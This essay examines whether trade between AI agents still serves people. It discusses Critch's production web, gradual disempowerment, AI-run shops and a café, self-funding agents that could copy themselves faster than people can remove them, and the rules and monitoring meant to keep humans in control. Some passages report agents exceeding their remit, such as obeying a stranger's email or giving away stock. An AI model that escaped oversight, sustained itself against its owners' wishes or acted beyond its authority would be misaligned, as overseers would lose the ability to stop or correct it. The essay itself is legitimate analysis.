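Suppose a robot produces 12 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and a new robot takes 10 tonnes to build. A hundred robots then produce 1,200 tonnes, enough for 120 robots. After ten cycles there are 619 robots. This loop produces more of its own inputs than it uses up, unlike the two services, which need $100 from outside to keep $900 of trade going. It would shrink only if each robot produced less than 10 tonnes.

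A productive loop can serve people perfectly well if someone takes part of the output for them:

| Share of the steel that people take | Robots after one cycle, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| 10% | 108 |
| One-sixth | 100 |
| 25% | 90 |

At 10%, people get 120 tonnes of steel from the first cycle and more from every later one. The machines and the trade between them are much the same as when people get nothing; the difference is that somebody with a claim on the steel uses some of it.

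Von Neumann assumed unlimited land and labour, so his loop takes nothing from anyone outside it. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, added a resource that nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy. He also dropped the usual division of spending into consumption by people and investment in machines. In his model, both people and machines use resources to maintain themselves, improve or multiply. In his comparison, reported in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, food for people and electricity for machines serve the same economic function. The two groups' spending has to add up to total output.

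Korinek concludes that an economy of machines alone is feasible. Productive machines can leave people better off, but they may also compete with people for a resource in fixed supply. A closed loop of machines could then harm people by bidding up the price of the land and energy they need to live.

### Do loops form only by accident?

Alexander's historical argument is that the first companies must sell to people, and later ones to those companies. This implies that such a loop should not normally form. A very rich person could pay for a loop that serves nobody, but would have no obvious reason to. Alexander thought the same reasoning applied to ownership, since people have to fund the first companies, though he was less sure of this. The remaining possibility is that a loop forms by accident.

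The argument explains how companies begin, but not what keeps them going. Human customers both start and sustain the two services, whose trade fades away without them. But people could buy the robot companies' first thousand tonnes of steel and then lose interest, and the loop their purchases started would still grow by 20% every cycle.

Productive loops also make money, so people have an ordinary reason to build them. Steel mills already use machines made of steel. An investor might put all her dividends back into such companies for thirty years, expecting to take money out later. Alexander's argument therefore requires a smaller accident than it first appears. People can build the loop deliberately, and the person entitled to the output then only has to die, forget about it, or leave a program with an instruction to reinvest and never change it.

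Competition could then spread a change that began by accident. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines more than replace themselves. If buyers cannot reliably tell these mutants from machines that work properly, prices fail to direct resources to the right uses.

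Such a machine could spread even if it started out rare. Suppose that one machine in a thousand leaves an average of 1.1 copies of itself each generation, while the others leave exactly one. After 73 generations, the fast copiers are the majority. The first faulty machine can therefore arise by accident and still spread because it copies itself faster. This is an illustration rather than a result from Ely and Szentes, and it assumes that nobody notices in the meantime.

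Ling and colleagues found closed groups of wallets on x402, which also suggests that people will sometimes pay for a loop on purpose, perhaps because they benefit from a high payment count. But those wallets produced nothing, so they are not evidence that a productive loop has escaped its owners' control.

Alexander's reasoning explains why most machine trade serves people now. It gives less assurance about a future where machines can maintain and reproduce the whole supply chain themselves. He considered one deliberate exception, an automated charity that funds mathematics research indefinitely. It would influence the economy only in proportion to the money it held. The same is true of any non-human buyer, so the division of income matters more than the number of companies between a mine and a shop.

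### The production web

Critics of the reassuring view don't need to assume that anyone builds a pointless loop. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells a story, called the production web, in which technology companies sell software that can do much of a manager's job. Firms that use it make decisions and close deals faster, so firms that don't use it fall behind. Over time, highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can eventually operate without any input from outside companies.

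People do well for a while in this story. They get many goods at very low prices, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But the companies' aims come from software trained on what worked in business, and amount roughly to maximising production. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Low prices also make it hard to bring a legal case, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. In the end, production uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

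Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and stricter countries give way. The ending is the same in all three because whoever automates more produces more. If he is right, making one company behave better would achieve little, because a less careful competitor would take its place.

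This is a strong reply to Alexander. Every company in the web could have begun by selling to people, and every step towards automation could have been profitable for its human owners, so no single decision would cut the connection to people.

The argument is weakest on what happens to the profits. Commenters on the post asked why a company that does what its shareholders want would aim at production for its own sake. An automated company can trade with other automated companies, invest almost everything it earns, and still pay its owners when they ask. Critch answered that boards would ask to be consulted less and less, because each consultation slows the company down. The boards would all prefer a slower race but would fail to agree on one. Some commenters replied that a system that drifts from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is a badly aligned AI, and that competition is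 not the main fault.

They also disputed how much competition punishes owners who spend money on themselves. Suppose that everyone earns the same return, that the average owner reinvests 99% of it, and that one careful owner reinvests only 95%. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the whole economy has grown by a factor G, the careful owner's part of it has changed by a factor of

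G^(0.95/0.99 − 1)

For G = 10,000, this is 0.69, so the owner has lost about a third of her relative position while becoming almost 7,000 times richer. This pressure would take a very long time to eliminate human consumption. It would work much faster if human oversight also lowered the return, as Critch expects, or if richer owners could use their position to take what others had.

### Wages and dividends

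*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the economic case more generally. People now influence the economy because it needs their work and because they spend what they earn. If AI becomes the cheaper choice for nearly every job, both kinds of influence weaken. A company that no longer needs workers has less reason to keep them healthy or educated, and customers without wages have less to spend. This can happen without any AI seeking power, because ordinary decisions about costs are enough. Anyone who refuses to make those decisions loses business to competitors.

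Economists' models support the claim about wages. Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. In a simulation from Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks and then collapse, though the threshold depends on the chosen parameters. Korinek also rejects the idea that the economy must support people because it needs customers. He says machines could supply the demand as well as the work, although he does not want that outcome.

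*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. If social disruption slowed that progress, this loss of power might stall before machines could do without people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 response, gives the most direct reply. It accepts that human wages disappear, but argues that this does not show production would stop serving people, because all the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition gives them no reason to hand over ownership, since they can let AI systems run everything without supervision and still keep the profits. Even if AI systems did earn wages, they are so easy to copy that their pay might fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

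That reply is convincing about humanity as a whole, but much less reassuring for most individuals. It comes with the caveat that only a small fraction of people might own significant capital. Someone with no wages, assets or benefits has no final demand, however badly they need a new boiler, so production would still serve people, but very few of them. Governments could redistribute the income, but most would first have to change how they raise revenue. Korinek notes that they now rely mainly on taxing labour, and expects them to move to taxing consumption and eventually the accumulation of AI itself.

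Kulveit returned to the argument in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), which criticises economists for assuming secure property rights. Owning a share often means having an entry in a database that a company or a state maintains, and the entry is worth something only as long as somebody enforces it. People who contribute nothing to production and understand far less than the systems around them may find it harder to rely on that enforcement. Their preferences may also be easy to change, much as parents can change what a five-year-old wants.

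Kulveit adds that an analysis resting on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, would hold in only 0.6% of cases. That calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which they probably aren't, since a government that protects property well may also protect people from manipulation. It is still a fair reason not to treat human ownership as fixed in the model.

### Who gets the income, and who decides what to do with it?

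Both sides can accept that machines do nearly all the work, that most sales are between machines, and that wages fall close to nothing. They disagree about whether people continue to receive the income and make the investment decisions.

The two services show why the length of the chain cannot settle this. They have $100 of income left over, and somebody uses it to buy $100 of analysis. Here are three possibilities:

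| Who receives the income | Who decides how to spend it | What the $100 buys |
|---|---|---|
| People | The same people | Analysis they want to read |
| People, on paper | A program that reinvests everything | Plans for expanding the two services |
| AI systems with assets of their own | Those AI systems | Analysis for their own projects |

In all three cases, total sales are $1,000, machines trade $900 among themselves, and the average dollar is ten steps from final use. National accounts might record the first purchase as consumption and the second as investment, but both count as final demand. The third has no settled category, though Kulveit observes that economists should probably call it consumption if an AI that owns capital spends it on its own goals. A short chain would not guarantee that production serves people either, because an AI with its own money and its own machine might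 buy nothing from anyone and serve only itself.

For now, ownership lies with people and their organisations. The checking agent cannot own the $0.42 it keeps from each sale, because the law does not treat a program as a person. That could change in at least two ways. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one, in which robots become legal persons. They promise to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators, but soon become the world's main producers and consumers. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and it depends on lawmakers granting robots that status.

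The other way requires less from lawmakers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies run by AI systems and owned by people. If such a company did well, its owner might rationally offer the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. This qualifies the claim that competition gives owners no reason to share income with AI. But an owner would offer a salary only if doing so improved the AI's work, and could presumably stop paying it. If the salary were small, most of the income would still go to people.

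Control over investment looks less secure than ownership, because owners can give up control without any change in the law. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that investors may earn most by pooling their capital and letting a few people or AI systems decide how to use it. Each investor would still own a share, but few people would choose a fund that consulted its investors if all such funds earned less.

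People could also keep their income and their right to choose and still get little of value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper summarised in Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 447*, warns of a "Hollow Economy" in which agents meet every measurable target but miss what people wanted, so output rises as its usefulness falls. The paper proposes much more checking as the remedy. Clark suspected that AI had written some of the paper's theory sections, so the formal argument may deserve less weight than the idea. The idea is plausible, since a person who can't judge a report may keep paying for bad ones.

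The strongest case for worry in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* involves a similar scenario. People might come to accept AI systems using some resources for the systems' own purposes, and prefer assistants that don't mention the cost. People would still own their savings, but a growing part of the economy would do nothing for them.

Production can still serve a person who has delegated the decisions about it. If the woman put her savings into a fund that reinvested everything for twenty years, the companies it owned might trade almost entirely with other machines. They would still be working for her if she could find out what they were doing and sell her shares to pay for a new heating system. If the fund had no way to pay her, or she no longer knew it existed, the companies could make the same trades and none of the proceeds would reach her.

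## When does a purchase count as requested by a person?

The checking agent's $0.08 model run has a legal buyer, and it helps to produce a report that a woman wants to read. But she didn't ask for the run and doesn't know about it. Whether it meets the human-request criterion depends on what counts as asking. There are at least five possible readings:

| Reading | A purchase counts as requested if |
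|---|---|
| Origin | A person's act started the chain |
| Authority | Every step falls within authority that a person gave |
| Purpose | The purchase serves what the person asked for |
| Benefit | The value ends with people outside the chain |
| Control | A person can see the chain and stop it |

The benefit reading is meant to exclude services that only pass money among themselves. Under this reading, the woman is outside the chain because she buys the report to use it and sells nothing to the services.

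The model run passes the origin test because her instruction started the chain. It passes the authority test because she allowed her assistant to spend up to $5.00, and people at each company allowed its program to buy what it needed. If all the authority had to come from her, the run would pass only if her instruction covered whatever the report required. It passes the purpose test as long as the checking agent really ran the model on her draft, and it passes the benefit test because she gets the report and the companies' owners get their margins.

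Control is the weak point, because she can cancel the job before her assistant pays the $2.00 but can't see or stop the check. Each company can switch off its own program, but nobody sees the whole chain. These limits matter little for a job that ends within minutes and can't cost her more than $5.00, but they matter more when the instruction has no end.

### Shops with an AI manager

A standing instruction lets an agent keep buying without asking its principal again. Some are very open-ended, such as "Keep this business profitable." Andon Labs, a startup, has given instructions like this to AI agents in real shops. According to IntuitionLabs, Andon Labs wants to prepare for businesses that AI agents run without human involvement, and its best-known early project was Project Vend, with Anthropic.

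The two companies also put an AI-run vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. The agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, as Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes. Reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A person had requested each free snack in the ordinary sense, but the agent didn't work for the reporters. A usable criterion therefore has to specify whose request counts.

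Andon Labs then signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. On its blog, which blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes, the company said it left Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it". Luna chose the products and prices. Bloomberg's 2026 article about the shop is headlined *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*. By September, Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes.

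Accounts differ on how much Luna decided alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and takes broken tools and strategic questions to a board. SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. If SFGate is right, the shop does well on human control but is poor evidence of what an agent does under an open instruction.

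The company's café in Stockholm is better documented. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started in mid-April 2026 with $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details. Mona set up the electricity, advertised for staff and secured permits for outdoor seating. It also found a customer who paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away and a startup that paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Revenue passed $4,000 in the first fourteen days.

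By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, although Andon Labs hoped that the spending was mostly setup costs. Sales were still low in November, with fewer than ten on most days, and on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

Some of Mona's orders are useful test cases. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. According to Andon Labs, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches when fresh ones spoiled. One of the company's staff blamed Mona's limited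 memory, because earlier orders dropped out of the text the agent could process.

The egg order meets the origin and authority tests, because Andon Labs started the project and the order was within Mona's budget. It fails the purpose test if the purchase must actually help, but passes if it is enough that the agent was trying to run a café. The looser version is easy to satisfy, since an agent can connect almost any purchase to profit.

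According to one of its staff, Andon Labs also wanted to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people and runs a business. Useless purchases serve that purpose fairly well. The purpose reading therefore gives different results depending on whether "purpose" means the instruction or the reason for giving it. The instruction is more practical to use, because a court or an auditor can read it.

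The café passes the benefit test because customers drink the coffee and baristas earn wages. It also passes the control test because the staff noticed the eggs at once and Andon Labs can close the café. Both trials used models available in the first half of 2026, so better models may well stop ordering eggs. That would improve the results on the purpose test, but the instruction would be just as open-ended.

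### Agents that pay for their own hosting

An agent that earns money can use it to stay switched on. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The last term covers failed attempts, which still cost money. A self-funding agent doesn't need a sponsor, so it could keep running after its creator loses interest or disappears.

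The project that drew most attention to this idea was *Automaton*, open-source software by Conway Research. Its creator, Sigil Wen, announced it in February 2026 as an AI that earns its own existence. According to the project's description page, a person writes a "genesis prompt", the agent's first instruction, and the software creates a wallet for the agent. As the balance falls, the agent switches to cheaper models and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent that does well can start copies of itself, fund their wallets and write their genesis prompts. Fixed rules forbid the agent from causing harm or deceiving people, even to survive, and give its creator full rights to audit changes.

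In TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen says that thousands of agents were running within days, that he was loading $1,000 of server credits at a time, which they used up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He was deliberately vague about what earned money because, he said, successful agents wouldn't advertise their methods. Christopher notes in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (2026) that nobody had yet verified whether the project's hosting service worked at any meaningful scale.

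Fortune Cat, an agent on that service, reports in Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* that it had about $7.61 left after more than 230 hours. All 371 worker agents it had started had stopped. The post lists writing, research and software services as ways to earn money but reports no earnings, and it ends with a request for tips.

The fullest record comes from a different project, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), in which six agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a budget but no assigned task, and would stop running when the money was gone. The researchers removed a standard instruction that began "You have no independent goals" and told the agents they were artificial life. Activity that the agents started themselves then rose steeply, though other changes at about the same time may have contributed.

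None of the six earned enough to continue. The opening balance was $600, and from 9 May the researchers paid a $15 daily allowance to keep the agents going. In mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by the agent sami, the first money any of them had earned outside an assigned task. On its blog, samiopenlife, sami reports spending $2,370 and earning $50 in 79 days. The spending figure is exactly 79 times a daily budget of $30, so it may have been calculated from the budget rather than from actual bills. If both figures are right, sami earned back about 2% of its costs.

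Masumori and colleagues give two reasons. The agents were much better at solving a problem they were given than at finding work that would pay. They also couldn't get past sign-up pages, which ask for a phone number or set a test that only people are supposed to pass. Qu and colleagues do cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week, before costs, by publishing over 2,000 blog posts.

The documented cases are agents that tried to cover their own costs but relied on a person's money. An agent that succeeded would be harder to classify. Its hosting bill would meet the origin criterion, since a person wrote the first instruction, but it is less clear whether the payment would be authorized. A person may have allowed the agent to spend its initial $600, but that permission doesn't necessarily cover money it earns later.

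Whether a purchase serves a person's purpose depends on what that person asked for. If the creator only told the agent to survive, every hosting bill serves that request, and the request puts no limit on what else the agent does. If the creator asked for useful essays, hosting is an ordinary business expense. Whether the purchase benefits anyone also depends on the agent's customers. A self-funding agent that sells books to people does something for them, even if it spends all its profit on keeping itself running. One that earns money by trading against other programs might do nothing for anyone.

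Requests from strangers also complicate this case. The agent sami built a small game largely because someone suggested it in a forum. Another agent, liv, took a password-like key from an unsolicited email and used it in a command before checking who had sent it. In both cases, the request came from a person who was not the agent's principal.

Under the control reading, the answer is clear for now because people can still stop these agents. Masumori and colleagues could halt any of theirs. According to Qu and colleagues, even an agent that covers its costs stops when its host shuts it down. That changes if the agent can copy itself to new hosts faster than people remove the copies. A creator could still keep some control by making all the copies share one wallet and withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have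 a reason to set them up.

### Services that buy only from each other

The analysis and data services might instead have no human customers and spend everything they earn on each other's output. A small real example comes from Void Stitch's *Inside an AI-agent economy*, an essay in the voice of one of five AI agents that share a marketplace called the Colony. The agents had published 284 pieces of work, priced between $0.01 and $0.10. They were also the only buyers, with 85 purchases worth at most $8.50 in total. One agent made 40–50% of the purchases, mostly of checklists and methods for evaluating work.

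The agents did not intend to be so isolated. They sent 57 personal emails to possible customers and received no replies. The essay, itself an attempt to find human readers, attributes this to an unknown web domain and to the emails openly coming from an AI. The work may also have been of little use to anyone.

The Colony's purchases meet the origin criterion, and probably the authority criterion, because somebody set up the agents and the marketplace. They fail the benefit criterion because no customer outside the group has paid for the work or, as far as the essay reports, used it. Whether they meet the purpose criterion again depends on the request. They do if the organisers wanted to watch agents trade.

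Agents can also start trading without anyone specifically asking them to. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents in a test environment needed energy to keep operating and had limited resources. They produced things, exchanged resources and negotiated over opportunities, although nobody had given them economic instructions. Their purchases would still count as requested by a person if the test is where the activity originated, because the researchers built the environment and started it.

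The four cases together give these results:

| Reading | Heat-pump report | Profitable business | Self-funding agent | Two services trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authority | Yes, through several companies | Yes, within its budget | Only if it covers later earnings | Only if their owners allowed it |
| Purpose | Yes, if the check is of her draft | Often hard to tell | Only as far as the first instruction goes | No, unless someone asked for the trade itself |
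| Benefit | Yes | Yes, if it has customers | Depends on who buys its work | No |
| Control | Partly | Yes in the trials | Yes, until it can outrun removal | Yes, if an owner still checks |

All four cases count as requested under the origin reading, so it can't distinguish an ordinary errand from two programs that trade with each other for no one. The benefit reading distinguishes them best, but it is a poor test of whether anyone wanted a particular purchase, since the café meets it even when it orders eggs.

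### Drexler's bounds and Ngo's objection

Drexler's case for AI services depends on the limits set for each job, not on who requests it. A checking agent with one draft, $0.50 and two minutes can't do much harm, whether its client is a person or a program.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed this argument with Drexler and summarised it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a post on his blog Thinking Complete. In his summary, each service aims to do its current task well rather than to shape the future. A system of many services need not behave like a single agent with one goal, because its parts can compete with and criticise each other.

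Applied to purchases, the argument explains why the heat-pump chain is harmless. It also shows what changes when an agent earns money. A budget limits an agent because it runs out. If an agent starts with B dollars, costs c a day to run and earns r a day, it lasts B/(c − r) days. With $600 and costs of $15 a day:

| Earnings per day | How long the $600 lasts |
|---|---|
| $0 | 40 days |
| $5 | 60 days |
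| $10 | 120 days |
| $14 | 600 days |
| $15 or more | No limit |

The budget stops limiting the agent once the agent is what Qu and colleagues call self-funding. A limit on total spending would still work: an agent that may spend $600 in total stops after 40 days, however much it has earned.

A bounded job can also be part of an unbounded one. Each of Mona's orders was for a fixed quantity at a fixed price, but the instruction didn't specify when to stop ordering. A seller that sees only one order would have no way to tell whether it belongs to an unbounded job.

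Ngo doubted that useful AI would stay within such bounds. His central point is a dilemma. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single, unified agent. He gives several reasons:

- Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he didn't see how separate services could share that work.
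- If many services need the same abilities, it is cheaper to build them into one system that learns new tasks quickly.
- Companies will remove people who slow things down. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, there is no reason to keep the executive, and the combined system may get a goal such as "maximise shareholder value".
- Something has to choose and combine the services. That coordinator would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, so it might not be bounded even if every service beneath it were.

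According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that a system with an unbounded business goal would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the coordinator from bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete.

The shop trials support part of Ngo's argument. According to Fortune (2026), each of Andon Labs' businesses has a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with subagents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. The lead agent is the coordinator Ngo described, and its instruction is close to the one he predicted. People also want to try open-ended agents. In September 2026, Andon Labs released Pion, software that lets other people hand a business over to agents. Pion is a research preview and has a waiting list.

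The café and the shop have lost money, and human staff corrected many of the mistakes, so the trials don't show that open-ended agents win. Coding agents now routinely give parts of long jobs to dozens of subagents, which counts against Ngo's point about dividing tasks. But those subagents report to a lead agent that keeps the overall plan, which fits his worry about coordinators. Drexler was probably right that bounds limit services, but they don't limit whoever is free to keep ordering new ones.

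### Open instructions and long chains

At the café, Andon Labs instructed Mona, and Mona or its procurement subagent ordered the eggs, so a person was only two or three steps from the purchase. The $0.08 model run was four steps from the woman, yet its purpose is much clearer. In this comparison, an open-ended first instruction weakens the criterion more than a long chain does.

Human requests differ in how much they cover. The woman's request leads to 64 others and then ends. If Luna makes 24 decisions a day, one instruction covers about 26,000 decisions over a three-year lease. Nobody could have had most of them in mind when signing the lease.

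An open instruction also lacks the details needed to check a purchase. In a long chain, someone who has the original request can still check the result against it. But Mona's instruction didn't mention eggs or stoves, so only someone who knew the café could find the mistake. The authority reading has the same problem, because nearly any purchase falls within a very open instruction.

Length weakens control more. Andon Labs can switch off one agent and stop all its purchases. To stop a chain through five companies, the woman would have to find each of them, and by then the money would have moved. Benefit depends on who receives the output and the income, so length and openness have little effect on it.

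The openness of an instruction and the length of the chain can affect each other. An agent with an open instruction can decide to build a long chain, as Fortune Cat did when it started 371 workers. A handover can also make a narrow instruction more open by dropping a restriction, though in the office tests by Xu and colleagues this mostly happened at the first step.

An open instruction, such as to keep a business profitable, can be more than a weak request if somebody regularly reviews what is done under it. Owners have always given shop managers such instructions, and most people would say that a manager's orders are placed on the owner's behalf. But the owner also sees the accounts, can ask about particular purchases, and can replace the manager, and these regular reviews renew the request. Reviewing an agent's work can renew an open instruction in the same way. If the reviews stop, the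 instruction becomes a poor sign of what anyone wants, because an agent, unlike a manager, will carry on without being paid or hearing from the owner.

### How separate should agent markets be?

Limits can also apply to a whole market. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin (deliberate or accidental) and by permeability, meaning how much the agents' markets and the human economy affect each other. They expect the current path to lead to a vast, unplanned agent economy with few barriers around it.

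They want barriers mainly to prevent contagion. Automated trading is thought to have triggered the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. Agents could cause something similar in other markets and act too fast for people to intervene, so Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards in place beforehand. They also worry about inequality, because people with more capable agents and more computing power would get better deals.

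A separate currency for agents is one possible barrier between the agent market and the wider economy. In one example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for agent currency from the other, and can later spend this money on something its own user wants more. Agents could exchange the currency for dollars or computing power only under rules, perhaps with a person overseeing the exchange. A collapse in the agent market would then do less damage outside it.

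Tomašev and colleagues don't recommend a complete seal, because people couldn't get anything out of a sealed market. Such a market would also fail the benefit reading, as would two services that trade only with each other. But the exchange between currencies is attractive for the control reading, because people could inspect the points where value enters or leaves, which are far fewer than the millions of one-cent purchases they can't inspect.

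A barrier only works if nearly everyone uses it. Permeability results from many people's choices, and no single company or agency sets it. Payments on x402 already use stablecoins, which agents can exchange for dollars, so the agent economy is open to the human one by default. Tomašev and colleagues also note that some separation could arise by itself if people and AIs find it hard to trade. This happened at The Colony. Its prices are in digital dollars and its agents wanted human customers, but nobody answered, so it ended up nearly closed off from the human economy.

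### Rules and what they cost

Each reading suggests a rule that a payment company, a hosting provider or a regulator could enforce:

| Reading | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A named person confirms the first instruction | Excludes ordinary scheduled purchases by companies, and a single confirmation proves little later |
| Authority | A cap on total spending and an expiry date | Useful work stops when either runs out |
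| Purpose | Renewed consent for new kinds of purchase | People's time and attention |
| Benefit | A minimum share of income from unrelated customers | Audits, loss of privacy, and harm to new sellers |
| Control | A log, a way to stop the agent, and a person responsible for both | Monitoring, and fewer places to run an agent |

Spending caps are the easiest to enforce because a program can enforce them. They limit how much an agent can lose but don't stop it from spending the money badly. The agents in *Agent Money Benchmark* mostly stayed within budget but still wasted at least a fifth of it by that test's measure. Signed mandates can already include caps and expiry dates, though both are optional.

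Expiry dates address a different problem, which is that people stop wanting things. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the person behind a standing instruction no longer wants its result. The chance that she still wants it is 54% after a year and 16% after three years. If the instruction expires every month unless she renews it, it can run for at most a month after she stops wanting it. The wallet on Base that kept paying one address for 52 days would have needed seven renewals under a one-week limit. But an agent that watches for a frozen boiler would also stop if its owner forgot to renew the instruction before going on holiday.

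Asking for consent to every purchase is too expensive. If a person's time is worth $30 an hour, ten seconds of attention costs about eight cents, as much as the model run itself. It makes more sense to ask only about unfamiliar kinds of purchase. This rule would have stopped the egg purchase if the person asked had known there was no stove. Developers are starting to add such checks. Jin and colleagues found that projects often responded to authorisation failures by adding permission or confirmation steps and keeping the signing key away from the agent. However, only 54.5% of the 376 reported problems they followed up had received any substantive response.

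A rule based on benefit would be the hardest to apply. An auditor would have to find out which wallets or companies belong together, as Ling and colleagues did for x402, and would sometimes be wrong. An honest new service that does not yet have outside customers looks much like a closed loop. The rule might work better as a test for public rankings and subsidies, where a false customer count does harm, than as a condition for being allowed to trade.

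Controlling an agent costs money for as long as it runs. Andon Labs says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its staff could read almost every exchange between its vending machines and customers. They could not read everything the models produced, including reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents, so the company used other AI agents to look for obvious problems. This makes monitoring affordable, but it adds another AI system whose work somebody has to trust.

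Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, objected to *Automaton* on similar grounds. Christopher quotes him as opposing agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". The software developer Nader Dabit replied that crypto has always advanced through odd experiments whose value was unclear at first. A rule could allow such experiments by requiring only that each agent have a person who can stop it. Hosting companies are well placed to enforce that requirement. However, Conway's hosting service is designed to sell servers to agents without a human account or an identity check. If one host required a responsible person and others did not, an agent that could pay its own bills would rent from the others.
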